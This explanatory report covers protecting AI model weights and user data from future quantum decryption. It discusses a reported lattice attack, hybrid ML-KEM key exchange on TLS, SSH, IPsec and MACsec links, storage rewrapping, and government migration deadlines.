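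In an evaluation for CRYPTREC, the Japanese government's cryptography programme, PQShield (2026) concluded that attacks on the structure did no better than general lattice attacks for the numbers of blocks used in ML-KEM. It also found that every version of ML-KEM met or exceeded its target security level.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers of results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for "module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings" (the title's wording, as quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). ML-KEM uses lattices from this family. A module lattice is built from several structured blocks, the rank is the number of blocks along each side of the table (three in ML-KEM-768), and the ring is the shifting pattern within each block. The attack therefore applies to a type of lattice that ML-KEM's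 defenders had considered safe from such attacks, but only when the lattices are far larger than ML-KEM's.

#### Faster in theory, slower in practice

The new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. Such an algorithm can be better in theory and worse in practice. As an invented example, suppose that for a lattice of size n the old attack takes 2^(n/5) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

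| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁰⁵ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2³²⁷⁷ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps |
| 1,048,576 | about 2^210,000 steps | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps |

The new attack is far slower than the old one at the first size and faster at the second, where neither could ever finish. But it makes larger keys less useful. Doubling the key size squares the work of the old attack but increases the work of the new one much less, so a defender could no longer count on larger keys to restore a comfortable security margin.

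Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Twenty-one independent cryptographers then published an assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). They described the scale of computation needed as "galactic", The Free Press Journal reports. Root.cz reports CIRG's preliminary estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of qubits. Nobody could build a machine with that many qubits, because the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

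CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It says the important question is whether any improvement could make the actual standards easier to break. It advises continuing the migration, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key methods, even if they are less efficient.

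Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. It found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using an ordinary computer, and none on unstructured systems using a quantum computer. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. The group therefore asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried and how much effort they had put in.

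#### Replies to the paper

Early criticism was mostly about how Anthropic handled the announcement. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes a cryptocurrency executive who thought the research had frightened people for no reason. Kobeissi, who had received a draft and called the research very significant, asked why Anthropic had let an "uncontrolled fear cycle" run for days.

Specialists agreed that the result was surprising but said it was far from practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM expected improvements but saw a very large gap between the theoretical attack and a practical one, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. In the same article, Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, said that a company that stopped migrating would be left with methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break.

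The proof has better support than the failed claims had. Anthropic published versions of the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, so a slip like Chen's is less likely to have gone unnoticed. It is still uncertain how far others can improve the method. HAWK is a warning, because its attackers also started from a theoretical route that did not yet work. But they were missing only one symmetry, and an attack on ML-KEM would have to require vastly less computation than it does now.

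### If someone breaks ML-KEM later

A break of ML-KEM would expose recordings made years earlier, just as a CRQC would. CIRG also recommends agile systems, which let engineers replace a broken method quickly, but these would protect only transfers made after the replacement. To protect recordings, a developer has to combine different methods before sending the weights.

What the break would expose depends on the kind of computer it needs:

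| What becomes possible | ML-KEM alone | X25519 and ML-KEM | X25519, ML-KEM and a second post-quantum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CRQC breaks elliptic curves only | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| An ordinary computer breaks ML-KEM, with no CRQC | Readable | Safe until a CRQC arrives | Safe |
| A quantum computer breaks both | Readable | Readable | Safe while the second method holds |

If an attack on ML-KEM needs a quantum computer, nobody can use it until one exists, and the machine may have to be much larger than the one that breaks elliptic curves. By then, general-purpose weights would have lost most of their value. In the worst case, a developer who had moved to a hybrid would be no worse off than one who had stayed with X25519. A sudden attack using ordinary computers would be more dangerous for weights, because it could come while the model was still near the frontier. In a hybrid, X25519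 would still protect the weights from that attack, unless AI also found a way to break elliptic curves.

Data about people gains the most from a second post-quantum method. Nobody knows how likely ML-KEM is to be broken, but suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a practical quantum attack on it within 25 years. The survey curves used earlier put the chance of a CRQC in that period at 85–92%. If the two events are independent, hybrid-encrypted traffic recorded today has about a 9% chance of becoming readable within 25 years. Adding a second method with an independent 10% chance of failure would cut this to about 0.9%. For weights that expire in two years, the chance is below 0.7% with ML-KEM as the only post-quantum method, even if the whole 10% risk fell within those two years.

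The independence of the two methods is doubtful and depends on which second method the developer chooses. fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* notes that HQC would survive an attack that worked only on lattices. But HQC, like ML-KEM, hides a secret behind noisy equations and saves space with a repeating pattern. A new technique for exploiting such patterns might therefore work against both, though nobody has shown that one does.

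FrodoKEM removes the pattern but is still a lattice method. The German security office recommended it for more conservative applications even before Anthropic's papers raised confidence in unstructured lattices. Classic McEliece, whose design dates to 1978, is based on codes and has withstood scrutiny the longest of the three. It also differs most from ML-KEM, which makes it attractive to combine with ML-KEM.

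The usual objection to these methods is their size, which matters little when transferring model weights. A full exchange takes about 13.5 KB with the middle version of HQC and 31 KB with the middle version of FrodoKEM. Classic McEliece public keys can reach 1.4 MB, which is far too large for loading a web page, but a 10 Gbit/s link sends that much in about a millisecond and then takes 27 minutes to send the weights. Software is the more serious problem, because few products support such combinations and a developer who wrote their own could easily introduce a bug that did more harm than the attack they feared.

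IPsec can mix a random pre-shared key into the key exchange, as specified in RFC 8784, and TLS 1.3 can combine a pre-shared key with a fresh exchange. Advances in attacking lattice-based or code-based schemes would not help an attacker defeat this protection, so it is unlikely to fail at the same time as they do.

Someone who steals the secret from a gateway only has to break ML-KEM, as if the developer had never added the secret. Administrators can limit the damage by regularly replacing the secret and deleting the old one, so that a later theft doesn't help decrypt earlier recordings. Delivering each new secret without public-key cryptography is manageable for a few links between a developer's own sites, but difficult with dozens of serving partners.

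## How are inter-site links and storage moved to post-quantum encryption?

Most links that carry weights can be moved to post-quantum encryption with a software update and a change of settings. They keep using AES, and most of the hardware that encrypts at hundreds of gigabits per second can stay, because an ordinary processor usually runs the key exchange and passes the AES keys to the encrypting chip. Finding all the links and getting a cloud provider or serving partner to upgrade the other end takes longer.

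A developer with several sites could work in this order:

1. List every place where a public-key method sets up or wraps a key.
2. Upgrade the SSH connections that administrators use to configure equipment.
3. Upgrade the key exchange on every link that carries weights or user data, then block the classical one.
4. Wrap stored data keys again, and re-encrypt the files that need it.
5. Replace signatures, starting with hardware whose built-in keys nobody can change.

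Administrators' connections are moved to post-quantum encryption early because they often carry new pre-shared keys for MACsec and IPsec. An attacker who recorded a session protected only by classical cryptography could later decrypt it with a quantum computer and obtain those keys.

Inter-site links move to post-quantum encryption before storage because an adversary recording their traffic collects more each day they use classical key exchange, while stored files are exposed only if someone copies them. Cisco's *Post Quantum Resistant Secure WAN* (2025) also puts wide-area links first, though Cisco sells the equipment for them.

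### Finding the exposed keys

The simplest way to make the list is to follow one weight file through every copy, including backups and partners' downloads. For each hop, engineers need to know the protocol, its version, who controls the other end and where the encryption stops. A TLS connection to a storage service often ends at a load balancer, which opens a separate connection to the servers behind it, so upgrading the first connection does not upgrade the second.

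A short packet capture shows which key-exchange method the machines actually used, not just what administrators intended when they wrote the configuration files, because TLS and SSH negotiate the method unencrypted. Neither the capture nor the files cover copies that a cloud provider makes between its own buildings, so the developer has to ask the provider about those.

A complete list of links matters more for weights than for most data, because every serving site receives the same file. If a developer upgrades eleven of its twelve links, an adversary who can tap the twelfth still gets the whole model. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that adversaries can concentrate on the shrinking share of sessions that remain classical. Until the last site is ready, the developer can withhold new models from it or deliver them another way.

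### Replacements for each protocol

| Link | Replacement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 and QUIC | Hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM | Standards-track specification since August 2026 (RFC 10024); widely used before that |
| SSH | Hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM | Informational specification since August 2026 (RFC 10042); OpenSSH's default since April 2025 |
| IPsec | ML-KEM exchange added to Diffie–Hellman (RFC 9370) | General method published in 2023; the ML-KEM specification was awaiting publication in August 2026 |
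| IPsec | Additional pre-shared key (RFC 8784) | Published in 2020 |
| MACsec | Pre-shared key and AES-256 | Available on existing equipment |
| MACsec with certificates | ML-KEM in the TLS handshake that sets up the keys | Reaching products in 2026 |

#### TLS

*Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) defines three hybrids. Two combine ML-KEM-768 with X25519 or P-256, and the third combines ML-KEM-1024 with P-384. Only the X25519 version is marked "recommended" in the official registry, but the P-384 version uses the largest ML-KEM parameter set and suits a link that carries model weights if both ends support it.

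The choice of curve also affects which software needs government certification. The ML-KEM software must be certified if the curve is X25519, while the elliptic-curve software must be certified if it is P-256 or P-384. A supplier that already has certified code for P-256 or P-384 can therefore add ML-KEM sooner.

TLS 1.2 has no hybrid key exchange, so connections that use it have to move to TLS 1.3. After the upgrade, engineers should discard old resumption tickets, which can carry the earlier classical secret into new sessions. Blanco-Romero and colleagues recommend requiring a new key exchange at every resumption and cutting ticket lifetimes, for example from a day to five minutes.

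#### SSH

OpenSSH has used a post-quantum hybrid key exchange by default since version 9.0, released in April 2022. The first default combined X25519 with sntrup761, which is lattice-based like ML-KEM, and version 10.0 changed the default to the ML-KEM hybrid. Many links between up-to-date servers therefore switched without anyone planning a migration.

Other SSH software may lag behind. In 2025 the GitLab issue *OpenSSH 10.1 will issue warnings* noted that an SSH library for the Go programming language supported the ML-KEM hybrid only in recent builds, and that developers had to enable it by hand.

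#### IPsec

The size of ML-KEM messages is a real problem for IPsec. Its opening messages usually travel as single packets, commonly limited to 1,500 bytes, and the protocol can't split them. Kampanakis (2026), in *Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol*, explains how RFC 9370 gets around this:

- The two gateways first run an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange, whose messages are small.
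- They encrypt the next messages with the resulting keys. IPsec can split these messages, so they can carry an ML-KEM exchange of any size.
- The gateways mix both shared secrets into new keys, which protect the traffic.

An adversary who later breaks the Diffie–Hellman exchange can read the ML-KEM messages, but still has to break ML-KEM. Kampanakis also allows ML-KEM-512 to be used alone in the first message, where it normally fits. This is a poor choice for protecting weights, because ML-KEM-512 is the weakest version of ML-KEM and is not combined with a classical key exchange.

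IPsec tunnels often stay up for a long time. A tunnel that began before the upgrade may keep deriving new keys from its old secret, so administrators should restart it instead of waiting for the next routine key change.

#### MACsec

MACsec can resist quantum attacks without ML-KEM. Cisco lists three settings: a pre-shared key with at least 256 bits of randomness, a 256-bit method for deriving the other keys from it, and AES-256 for the traffic.

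Where MACsec gets its keys from certificates, the handshake needs a post-quantum exchange too. According to Cisco's *Quantum-Ready Migration Guide*, release 26.1.1 of IOS XE, its operating system for many routers and switches, added this with ML-KEM. In a presentation, Cisco (2025) still described its work on MACsec key agreement as "pre-standard", so a developer whose fibre link has switches from different makers at each end should test them together before relying on the post-quantum exchange.

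### Silent fallback to a classical exchange

TLS and SSH use a key exchange method that both ends support. If only one end supports a hybrid method, they normally choose a classical one, and the transfer finishes as usual. The developer may therefore believe the link is safe while an adversary keeps recording traffic that could be decrypted later.

OpenSSH 10.1 and later warn the user when a connection uses a key exchange that isn't post-quantum. However, as Henderson explained in *openssh.com/pq.html* (2025), a message to the OpenSSH mailing list, the warning doesn't appear if the user's configuration sets its own list of key exchange methods. An administrator who restricted that list years ago to tighten security may have excluded the new hybrids and turned off the warning. The warning also goes unseen when a nightly backup script makes the connection, because nobody is watching its output.

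Network monitoring is more dependable. In TLS 1.3, the server's first reply contains a number for the chosen key exchange method: 4588 for X25519 with ML-KEM-768, 4589 for P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 and 29 for X25519 alone. A monitor at the edge of each site can log that number and raise an alarm if a large transfer uses a classical method. It should also flag sessions that resume without a new key exchange.

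Detection still comes after the data has left, so the developer should eventually remove the classical methods and let incompatible connections fail. Logging before blocking makes sense because blocking on the first day could cut off a partner or stop a backup. RFC 8784 needs the same attention because administrators can mark the additional pre-shared key as optional, which lets a gateway without it connect anyway.

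For IPsec, Kampanakis recommends rejecting any proposal without ML-KEM once administrators know the other gateway supports it. This also stops an active attacker on the network path from tricking two upgraded gateways into a classical key exchange. The attacker would have to break Diffie–Hellman with a CRQC during the negotiation, so nobody can attack traffic sent in 2026 this way.

### The overhead in a 2 TB transfer

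Moving from X25519 alone to its hybrid with ML-KEM-768 adds 2,272 bytes to a 64-byte key exchange. Sending a 2 TB file over a 10 Gbit/s link takes about 27 minutes, and the extra bytes add less than two microseconds.

If SSH changes keys every gigabyte, the transfer takes 2,000 key exchanges, which add about 4.5 MB, or 0.0002% of the file. The hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024 needs 3,330 bytes per exchange, which is also negligible for a file this size.

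Computing time is not an obstacle either. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (Bin Junaid, 2026) reports that recovering a shared key with ML-KEM-1024 took 44 milliseconds on a 24 MHz microcontroller. On a server, every post-quantum operation took less than a millisecond.

### Storage: wrap the key again, or encrypt the file again?

Stored files need to be migrated only if their data keys were wrapped with a public-key method or crossed an exposed link. The simplest replacement for public-key wrapping is an AES wrapping key held in a key management service. A developer who wants training machines to write backups they can't read still needs a public key, and can use ML-KEM.

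In Bin Junaid's design for small businesses, the customer's computer encrypts each file with AES-256 and protects the AES key with an ML-KEM-1024 public key. A separate key service holds the matching private key, so the cloud provider that stores the files can't read them. This separation would also suit model checkpoints.

An attacker who has an encrypted file and its wrapped key needs to break only ML-KEM, because doing so reveals the AES key that decrypts the file. Bin Junaid is therefore wrong to say that such an attacker would have to defeat both AES and ML-KEM. Protecting the file against a flaw in ML-KEM requires a second method of wrapping the key, such as elliptic-curve cryptography or a separate AES wrapping key, combined with ML-KEM so that the attacker must break both.

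Existing files are harder to handle, and a service can either rewrap their data keys or re-encrypt them. To rewrap a data key, the service decrypts the key and encrypts it under the new wrapping key, leaving the file unchanged. To re-encrypt a file, it generates a new data key, decrypts the whole file and encrypts it again with the new key.

Suppose a thief copies a database of RSA-wrapped data keys in 2026 but none of the checkpoints. In 2027 the developer rewraps the same data keys with AES, and in 2031 the thief steals a disk of checkpoints. Once a CRQC exists, the thief can unwrap the keys copied in 2026 and decrypt the disk, because the data keys never changed. If the developer had re-encrypted the checkpoints with new data keys in 2027, the old keys would not decrypt the stolen disk.

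| What the adversary already has | Wrap the data key again | Re-encrypt under a new data key |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the file nor the wrapped key | Enough | Unnecessary |
| The file, but not the old wrapped key | Enough, if the developer deletes every copy of the old wrapped key | Adds nothing for the stolen copy |
| The old wrapped key, but not the file | Doesn't help | Protects the file from later theft |
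| Both | Too late | Too late for the stolen copy |

The third row also covers an adversary who recorded a data key as it left the key service over a classical TLS connection. Re-encryption therefore helps in fewer cases than it first appears to, and the developer often can't tell which row applies. A reasonable rule is to re-encrypt if wrapped keys or connections to the key service may have been exposed and the contents will stay sensitive for many years. For most other files, rewrapping the data key is enough.

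Wrapping data keys takes far less time than re-encrypting the data. At a millisecond each, wrapping a million keys takes about 17 minutes, though unwrapping them first on an old hardware module may take longer. Re-encrypting the 30 PB of hourly checkpoints from the earlier example takes 35 days at 10 GB per second. Deleting most of those checkpoints would be quicker, and few developers need every hourly checkpoint from a finished training run.

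Automatic rotation in Amazon's key service changes the wrapping key for new data keys but does not rewrap existing ones. Old versions, snapshots and backups may also contain wrapped keys that the developer believes it has deleted.

No upgrade can protect a classically encrypted session that an adversary has already recorded, or a stolen file whose old wrapped key was stolen with it. If an old session carried passwords, access tokens or MACsec secrets, administrators can replace them before a CRQC arrives, but they can't do the same for model weights or users' conversations.

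### Why signatures follow a different clock

A developer can replace signatures later than key exchange because forging a signature doesn't decrypt recorded traffic. For this reason, the OpenSSH project plans to add post-quantum signatures in the future and says the only urgency is to retire classical signature keys before a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists.

Weights would still be at risk after that date. An attacker could compute the private key of a certificate authority that the developer trusts, issue a false certificate for site B and intercept the connection. The training site would then run a sound ML-KEM exchange with the attacker's machine and send it the newest model. Forged firmware for an encryption device could also expose the weights on every transfer.

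Certificates are fairly easy to replace once the software supports post-quantum ones, especially if the developer runs its own certificate authority, but hardware takes much longer. A network device checks its software in stages when it starts. In the Cisco equipment described in *Securing Campus and Branch Networks from Boot to Transport*, a chip called the trust anchor checks a small loader, which then checks the next loader and the operating system.

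If the first check relies on an RSA or elliptic-curve key fixed in the chip, a software update can't replace that key, so the owner has to buy new hardware. Post-quantum signatures on the later stages don't help, because an attacker who forges the first stage controls what the device checks afterwards.

A switch bought in 2027 and kept for ten years would be in use until 2037. In the expert survey cited earlier, the estimated chance of a CRQC by 2036 was 28–49%. A buyer should therefore ask about post-quantum boot checks now, even though nobody can yet exploit the old ones. AI chips are less of a problem if the developer replaces them every few years.

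All this assumes that forging a signature requires a quantum computer. The browser makers' move away from P-256 in December 2026 is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, because an attack using ordinary computers would make replacing signatures immediately urgent.

### What suppliers support

Support for post-quantum key exchange is widespread on the web. By late 2025, according to figures cited by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, more than half of the human-initiated traffic on Cloudflare's network used it. They also report that:

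- Amazon offers hybrid TLS on its two main kinds of load balancer
- Google has built post-quantum methods into Chrome and its internal services
- Microsoft aims to complete its transition by 2033

The Cloudflare figure covers people using websites and provides little evidence about transfers between data centres. A cloud provider's support for the new key exchange protects a developer only if the developer's own software also offers it.

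Cloudflare says hybrid post-quantum encryption took four years longer to arrive for IPsec than for TLS, and that the IPsec version has worked in tests with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. A developer can therefore use it to connect some existing branch equipment to Cloudflare's network, but still needs to test its own combination of gateways.

Post-quantum support can differ between products from the same company, such as Cisco's routers and firewalls. Cisco tried ML-KEM on three of its 8000 Series routers and says IOS XE has supported it since release 26.1. Cisco's *Preparing for Post Quantum Cryptography* does not schedule it for firewalls until late 2026. Cisco's *Quantum Safe Communications Roadmap* (2026) puts post-quantum support for IPsec and SSH in one firewall release and for some TLS functions in the next. A link between a new Cisco router and an older Cisco firewall can therefore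 still use classical key exchange.

Post-quantum boot checks are further behind. Cisco plans to start signing IOS XE with ML-DSA in the second half of 2026, though the plan may change, according to *The threat that's already happening*, an article by the reseller WWT.

For makers of AI accelerators, the main issue is device identity. Nvidia's H100 chip has an elliptic-curve identity key fixed in its hardware at the factory. A developer that releases data keys only to approved chips relies on this identity key, and no update can replace it in an existing H100. The network cards around the accelerators are usually easier to migrate, because they can encrypt with AES keys from a post-quantum exchange run in software.

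### Carrying disks, installing keys by hand and quantum key distribution

A developer could avoid public-key methods by sending the weights on a disk. A courier who delivers 2 TB in six hours matches the speed of a 740 Mbit/s link. That is fast enough for a few releases a year, but hourly 14 TB checkpoints need 31 Gbit/s, and no courier can deliver to another city every hour.

Sending a courier with only a 32-byte AES key gives the same protection from quantum attack as sending the disk, and the encrypted file can then travel over any link. Sending the disk is useful mainly where the link is slow. Either way, the developer has to trust the courier and the staff at both ends, and bribing one of them might be easier than breaking ML-KEM.

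Pre-shared keys on gateways and switches are more practical for regular transfers. Before NIST finished its standards, the NSA considered pre-shared keys a better short-term option than experimental post-quantum algorithms. Cisco's migration plan likewise starts with MACsec and symmetric keys from an outside source and adds ML-KEM later.

The work of managing shared secrets grows quickly with the number of sites. One training site that sends weights to 12 others needs 12 secrets. If 12 sites all exchange data directly, they need 66, and changing those every month means 792 replacements a year, each made at both ends of a link. Cisco's *Post-Quantum Security for Providers Solution Overview* describes a service that supplies session keys to equipment automatically. This saves labour, but the developer then has to trust the service and the way it delivers the keys.

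Quantum key distribution (QKD) sends a key as single particles of light. Measuring the particles disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect an eavesdropper's disturbance and discard that key. QKD needs special equipment, but not a quantum computer. Its supporters value it because its security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem that someone might solve.

Security agencies are mostly unconvinced:

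- The NSA does not recommend QKD for national security systems unless its limitations are overcome.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not endorse it for government or military use.
- In a joint paper in 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies said it was currently practical only for niche uses.

One objection to quantum key distribution (QKD) is that it doesn't prove who is at the other end, so the two sites still need a pre-shared secret or a signature. Photons also get lost in fibre, so a link much longer than about 100 km normally needs intermediate stations that hold the key unencrypted. An adversary who broke into one of those stations could read the key without disturbing any photons.

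QKD provides the forward secrecy that a fixed MACsec secret lacks, because it keeps producing fresh keys. A developer with two sites 50 km apart and its own fibre could add it to ML-KEM as a second layer. It makes little sense as a replacement for ML-KEM for weights, since it costs far more, covers fewer links and still leaves the partners to deal with.

For most developers, the best first step is to use a hybrid key exchange on every link and add a random pre-shared key on the few links between their own sites.

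## Which migration deadlines exist, and do they reach AI developers?

U.S. federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to put post-quantum key exchange on their most sensitive systems. No federal deadline applies directly to a private AI developer's own network links. A government contract could extend the deadlines to some of those links, and a cloud provider working to the same dates may upgrade others.

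### The federal deadlines

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Executive Order 14412, requires two groups of civilian systems to adopt post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The groups are "high value assets", which agencies designate individually, and "high impact systems", where a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do severe harm.

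Two days later, Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued detailed instructions in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). The instructions add other systems with highly sensitive data, including data "expected to remain mission-sensitive in 2030". All remaining systems should follow by 2035. Agencies had 120 days to submit a plan, and they must support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030.

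The memorandum's technical appendix is less favorable than the previous section toward two ways of protecting a link. Agencies may use hybrid methods, but the appendix calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". It also says that agencies should avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols", without giving a reason. This phrase can't mean AES itself, which NIST is keeping, so it probably means systems that depend on pre-shared keys. A developer can still use such keys on its own links, but an agency may be reluctant to accept them.

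Agencies may well miss these dates. In a 2025 audit for Congress, the Government Accountability Office checked whether 24 large agencies had listed their vulnerable cryptography, estimated the cost of replacing it and tested the new methods. None had fully done all three, MeriTalk reports, though some may have caught up since.

### NIST's phase-out, and a change from the draft

Moody and colleagues published the final version of NIST's transition report on 27 October 2026. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security explains that an organisation may keep using a deprecated method if it assesses and accepts the risk. Once a method is disallowed for a purpose, NIST's standards no longer permit its use for that purpose.

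NIST's 2024 draft deprecated keys with 112 bits of strength after 2030 but allowed stronger keys until 2035 without deprecating them first. NIST rates a key's strength by the work an ordinary computer would need to break it, which gives RSA-2048 112 bits and a 256-bit elliptic curve 128 bits. A table from the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB) has the same split for signatures, and Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes it for federal systems in general. The final version seems to have dropped the distinction. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves "at all approved key sizes after 2030".

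The change matters for weight transfers because most TLS connections use 256-bit curves. The draft would have deprecated RSA-2048 from 2031 but not Curve25519, and disallowed both after 2035. That preference makes no sense against a quantum computer, which would break Curve25519 before RSA-2048.

NIST may bring the dates forward, since it said in December 2026 that it would speed up the phase-out.

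### Dates in other countries

The NSA has separate rules for national security systems, which include classified networks. The table uses the December 2024 revision of these rules, called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 timetable, and the EU dates from a roadmap that member states drew up the same year. The dates for the other countries come from *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list that GSMA, the mobile operators' association, updated in February 2026.

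| Government | Main dates | Whom they address |
|---|---|---|
| United States, civilian systems | Key establishment on priority systems by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031, the rest by 2035 | Federal agencies |
| United States, national security systems (CNSA 2.0) | New purchases from 1 January 2027; general use by the end of 2031, with exceptions; full migration by 2035 | Operators of these systems and, through purchasing, their suppliers |
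| United Kingdom | Find vulnerable systems and plan by 2028, move the highest priorities by 2031, finish by 2035 | Guidance, mainly for large organisations and critical infrastructure |
| European Union | Start by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035 | Member states |
| Australia | Finish by 2030 | Government bodies, with advice for others |
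| Canada | 2031 and 2035 | Government departments |
| South Korea | Finish by 2035, after pilots from 2025 to 2028 | National roadmap |
| China | No migration date in GSMA's list | Not applicable |

China is choosing its own algorithms and accepted submissions from October 2025 to the end of June 2026. South Korea has already picked two of its own for establishing keys, SMAUG-T and NTRU+. A developer with a data centre in either country may have to support a national method there and ML-KEM elsewhere, and make sure that connections between the sites don't fall back to a classical key exchange.

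### What reaches a private developer

#### Directly

Executive Order 14412 gives instructions to agencies, not companies. It directs agencies to "assist" the owners of critical infrastructure with their migration plans, but sets those owners no deadline. If the government classed frontier data centres as critical infrastructure, the order would entitle their owners only to advice.

NIST's phase-out has the same limit. A private company that sells nothing to the government could lawfully keep using elliptic curves in 2036. This would probably get harder each year, as suppliers who want government customers stop supporting the old methods.

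#### Through a government contract

The order also gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a rule for "covered contractors". The rule would require them to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by 31 December 2030. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* says NIST expects the requirements to extend to many organisations that work with the government.

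The order doesn't define "covered contractors", and a proposed rule binds nobody until the council adopts a final one. How much the rule would protect model weights depends on which of a contractor's systems it covers.

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot for federal agencies at two of its twelve sites. If the rule covers only the systems that handle government data, the developer can upgrade those two sites and leave the other ten alone. This would protect the agencies' conversations from later decryption but leave the weights exposed, because the developer sends the same file to the other ten sites. A rule covering every system that handles the weights would protect them too, but nothing in the order suggests such a rule.

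Similarly, if a developer installs its model on a classified network, the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules apply to that network but not to the commercial copy of the model.

#### Through a cloud provider

Agencies can use only cloud services that have passed a federal security review called FedRAMP. Vought tells agencies to agree with these providers on who will upgrade what. He puts the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War in charge of the providers' migration. A provider that adds post-quantum key exchange for agencies will probably offer it to its commercial customers too, since maintaining two versions of the software costs more.

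This may be the most useful route for a developer that rents its computing power. MeriTalk reports that Eugenia Lostri, the Google policy analyst, told congressional staff that a cloud provider may handle much of the transition but customers will still have work to do. For a developer, that work covers its own transfer software, any fibre it leases separately and the equipment of its serving partners.

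One part of the order could help any developer. It requires CISA to publish, by 19 March 2027, the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of a product's cryptography that software can check automatically. A developer could then ask for this list before buying a switch or a storage system, instead of having to capture packets after installation to find a classical key exchange.

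#### Not at all

A developer that owns its data centres, moves weights over its own fibre and has no government customers falls outside all the American rules above. The foreign dates in the table make little difference, because they mostly apply to governments and critical infrastructure. Such a developer may have the best-protected links if it has encrypted them at every layer, but no outside deadline requires it to check them.

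### What companies have promised

*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their migrations in 2029, a year before the first federal deadline. Microsoft's new date replaces the 2033 target mentioned earlier. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun adding NIST's algorithms to their products, but Coker gives no completion dates for them.

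Lostri gave two reasons for Google's date. Earlier cryptographic transitions took more than a decade even though they were simpler, and in the past year researchers made "theoretical leaps in error correction and quantum algorithms" that could greatly reduce the size of quantum computer required. Google has some authority on the second point because its own researchers produced several of the estimates of that size. According to Coker, Microsoft has also warned that a CRQC could arrive within five years.

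Google also trains frontier models and moves them between its own data centres. A full migration should include those links, but the pledge, as reported, covers the whole company and doesn't specifically mention weights. The product announcements are even weaker evidence, because a company that offers ML-KEM to cloud customers may not use it on its private links, or may still allow a classical key exchange there when the other end requests one.

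A developer has a fair reason not to disclose which links still await an upgrade, since that would tell an adversary where to put a tap. It could still give a useful assurance by stating a date after which it sent no weights over connections that relied on classical key exchange. An outside auditor could check the claim against the developer's connection logs.

### What guidance on protecting weights asks for

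RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends that organisations deploying models encrypt the weights "at rest and in transit". It also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, secure servers and strict limits on access. RAND names no post-quantum method in these controls.

A developer could therefore follow the transit control exactly, with AES-256 and an elliptic-curve key exchange, and still send traffic that a CRQC could decrypt. The extra hardware requirement applies to stored copies, which a quantum computer threatens less if AES also wraps their keys. RAND's priorities are reasonable for a general guide, because stolen passwords and dishonest staff are a danger now. But the omission would be easy to fix by requiring any key exchange that protects weights to include ML-KEM, which an auditor could confirm from the opening messages of a connection.

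Customers and insurers often turn guidance like RAND's into checklists, so its wording matters beyond its own readers. A checklist that covers only whether weights are encrypted in transit would not distinguish developers who use a hybrid key exchange from those who don't.

### Why a 2030 deadline fits weights poorly

A fixed migration deadline suits secrets that last for decades. If a foreign ministry's cables stay sensitive for 25 years, each year of delay in migrating adds another year of cables to an adversary's archive.

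A general-purpose model sent at the end of 2026 will be four years old at the end of 2030. If its value halves every six months, as in the earlier calculation, 0.4% of that value will be left. Even if the developer does nothing, most of what an adversary can record before the deadline will be old models by then.

The relevant gap for weights is between the last transfer protected only by classical cryptography and the first CRQC. The table compares switching at the end of 2030, the deadline for priority systems, with switching at the end of 2035, the last date NIST allows. It assumes that the developer keeps sending new models and the adversary records every transfer.

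| CRQC arrives at the end of | Value left in the newest exposed weights, switch in 2030 | The same, switch in 2035 | Cables still sensitive, switch in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | All of it | All of it | 25 years' worth |
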